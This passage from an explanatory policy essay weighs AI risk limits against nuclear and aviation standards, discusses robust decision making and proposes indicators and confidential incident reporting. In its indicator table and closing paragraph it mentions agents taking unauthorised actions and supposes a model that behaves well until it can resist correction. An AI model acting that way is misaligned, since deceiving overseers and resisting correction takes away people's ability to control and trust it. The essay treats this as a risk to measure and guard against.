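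| American nuclear goal | 1 in 250,000 |

The first British limit is looser than the expected-deaths test because it limits the risk to each individual, regardless of how many people die together. Regulators usually treat large accidents more strictly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an accident killing 50 people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Scaled in proportion, the limit for an accident killing a billion people would be 1 in 100 billion a year. A society that treated AI like a nuclear power station would therefore demand far more than a break-even result, although these standards weren't designed for global catastrophes and can't determine what the limit for AI should be.

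A risk limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Aircraft engineers can calculate the risk of a crash from the failure rates of individual systems, without flying for a billion hours. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft crashes only if all three fail in the same hour, the risk of a crash is one in a billion per hour. Nobody can do this calculation for an AI model yet, because researchers don't know all the ways it can fail or whether its safeguards fail independently.

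AI companies mostly set limits on capabilities instead, such as how much a model can help someone make a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on who has access and what defences exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined 12 companies and found that none published the probability or severity of the risks it had identified. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence. That would be an improvement, because the public currently has no figures to judge.

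When the odds are this uncertain, it may be better to look for an option that does reasonably well whichever experts are right. Planners already use this approach, called robust decision making, for climate and disaster risks. In the road example, the full package saves a net 590,000 lives a year if the optimists are right, but loses a net 1.4 million if the pessimists are. A third option might be a narrow braking system that saves 200,000 lives a year and creates no catastrophic danger. It does worse than the full package if the optimists are right, much better if the pessimists are, and better than doing nothing in either case. The method can't produce such an option where none exists, and Ziosi and colleagues note that its suitability for advanced AI remains largely untested.

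### Signs that the balance is changing

Any assessment of AI will soon be out of date, so governments should decide in advance which measurements would lead them to revise it. Useful measurements compare similar tests or places over time.

| Area | AI is making people safer | AI is making people less safe |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners install more fixes before attackers use the flaws | Attackers exploit more flaws, or exploit them sooner |
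| Biology | Vaccines reach people sooner after an outbreak starts | Novices with AI begin to succeed at difficult laboratory work |
| Control of AI | Agents take fewer unauthorised actions in the same tests | Outsiders discover serious incidents before the developer does |
| Access to models | Defences spread before open models catch up | Open models catch up before owners can install defences |
| Everyday deaths | Total deaths fall faster in places that adopt a tool than in similar places that don't | Benefits in trials disappear in ordinary use |

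Raw counts of AI incidents can mislead because they will rise if more people use agents or investigators search harder, even if each agent becomes safer. A company can also make its record look better by searching less carefully. Aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which runs the system but doesn't regulate them. A similar body for AI could collect incident reports from every developer and publish rates instead of totals.

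Some dangers may give little warning. If a model behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, its safety figures would look reassuring until it was too late to correct it. Good results should therefore count for less than bad ones in assessing this danger, and developers would need evidence about how a model works internally as well as how it behaves.
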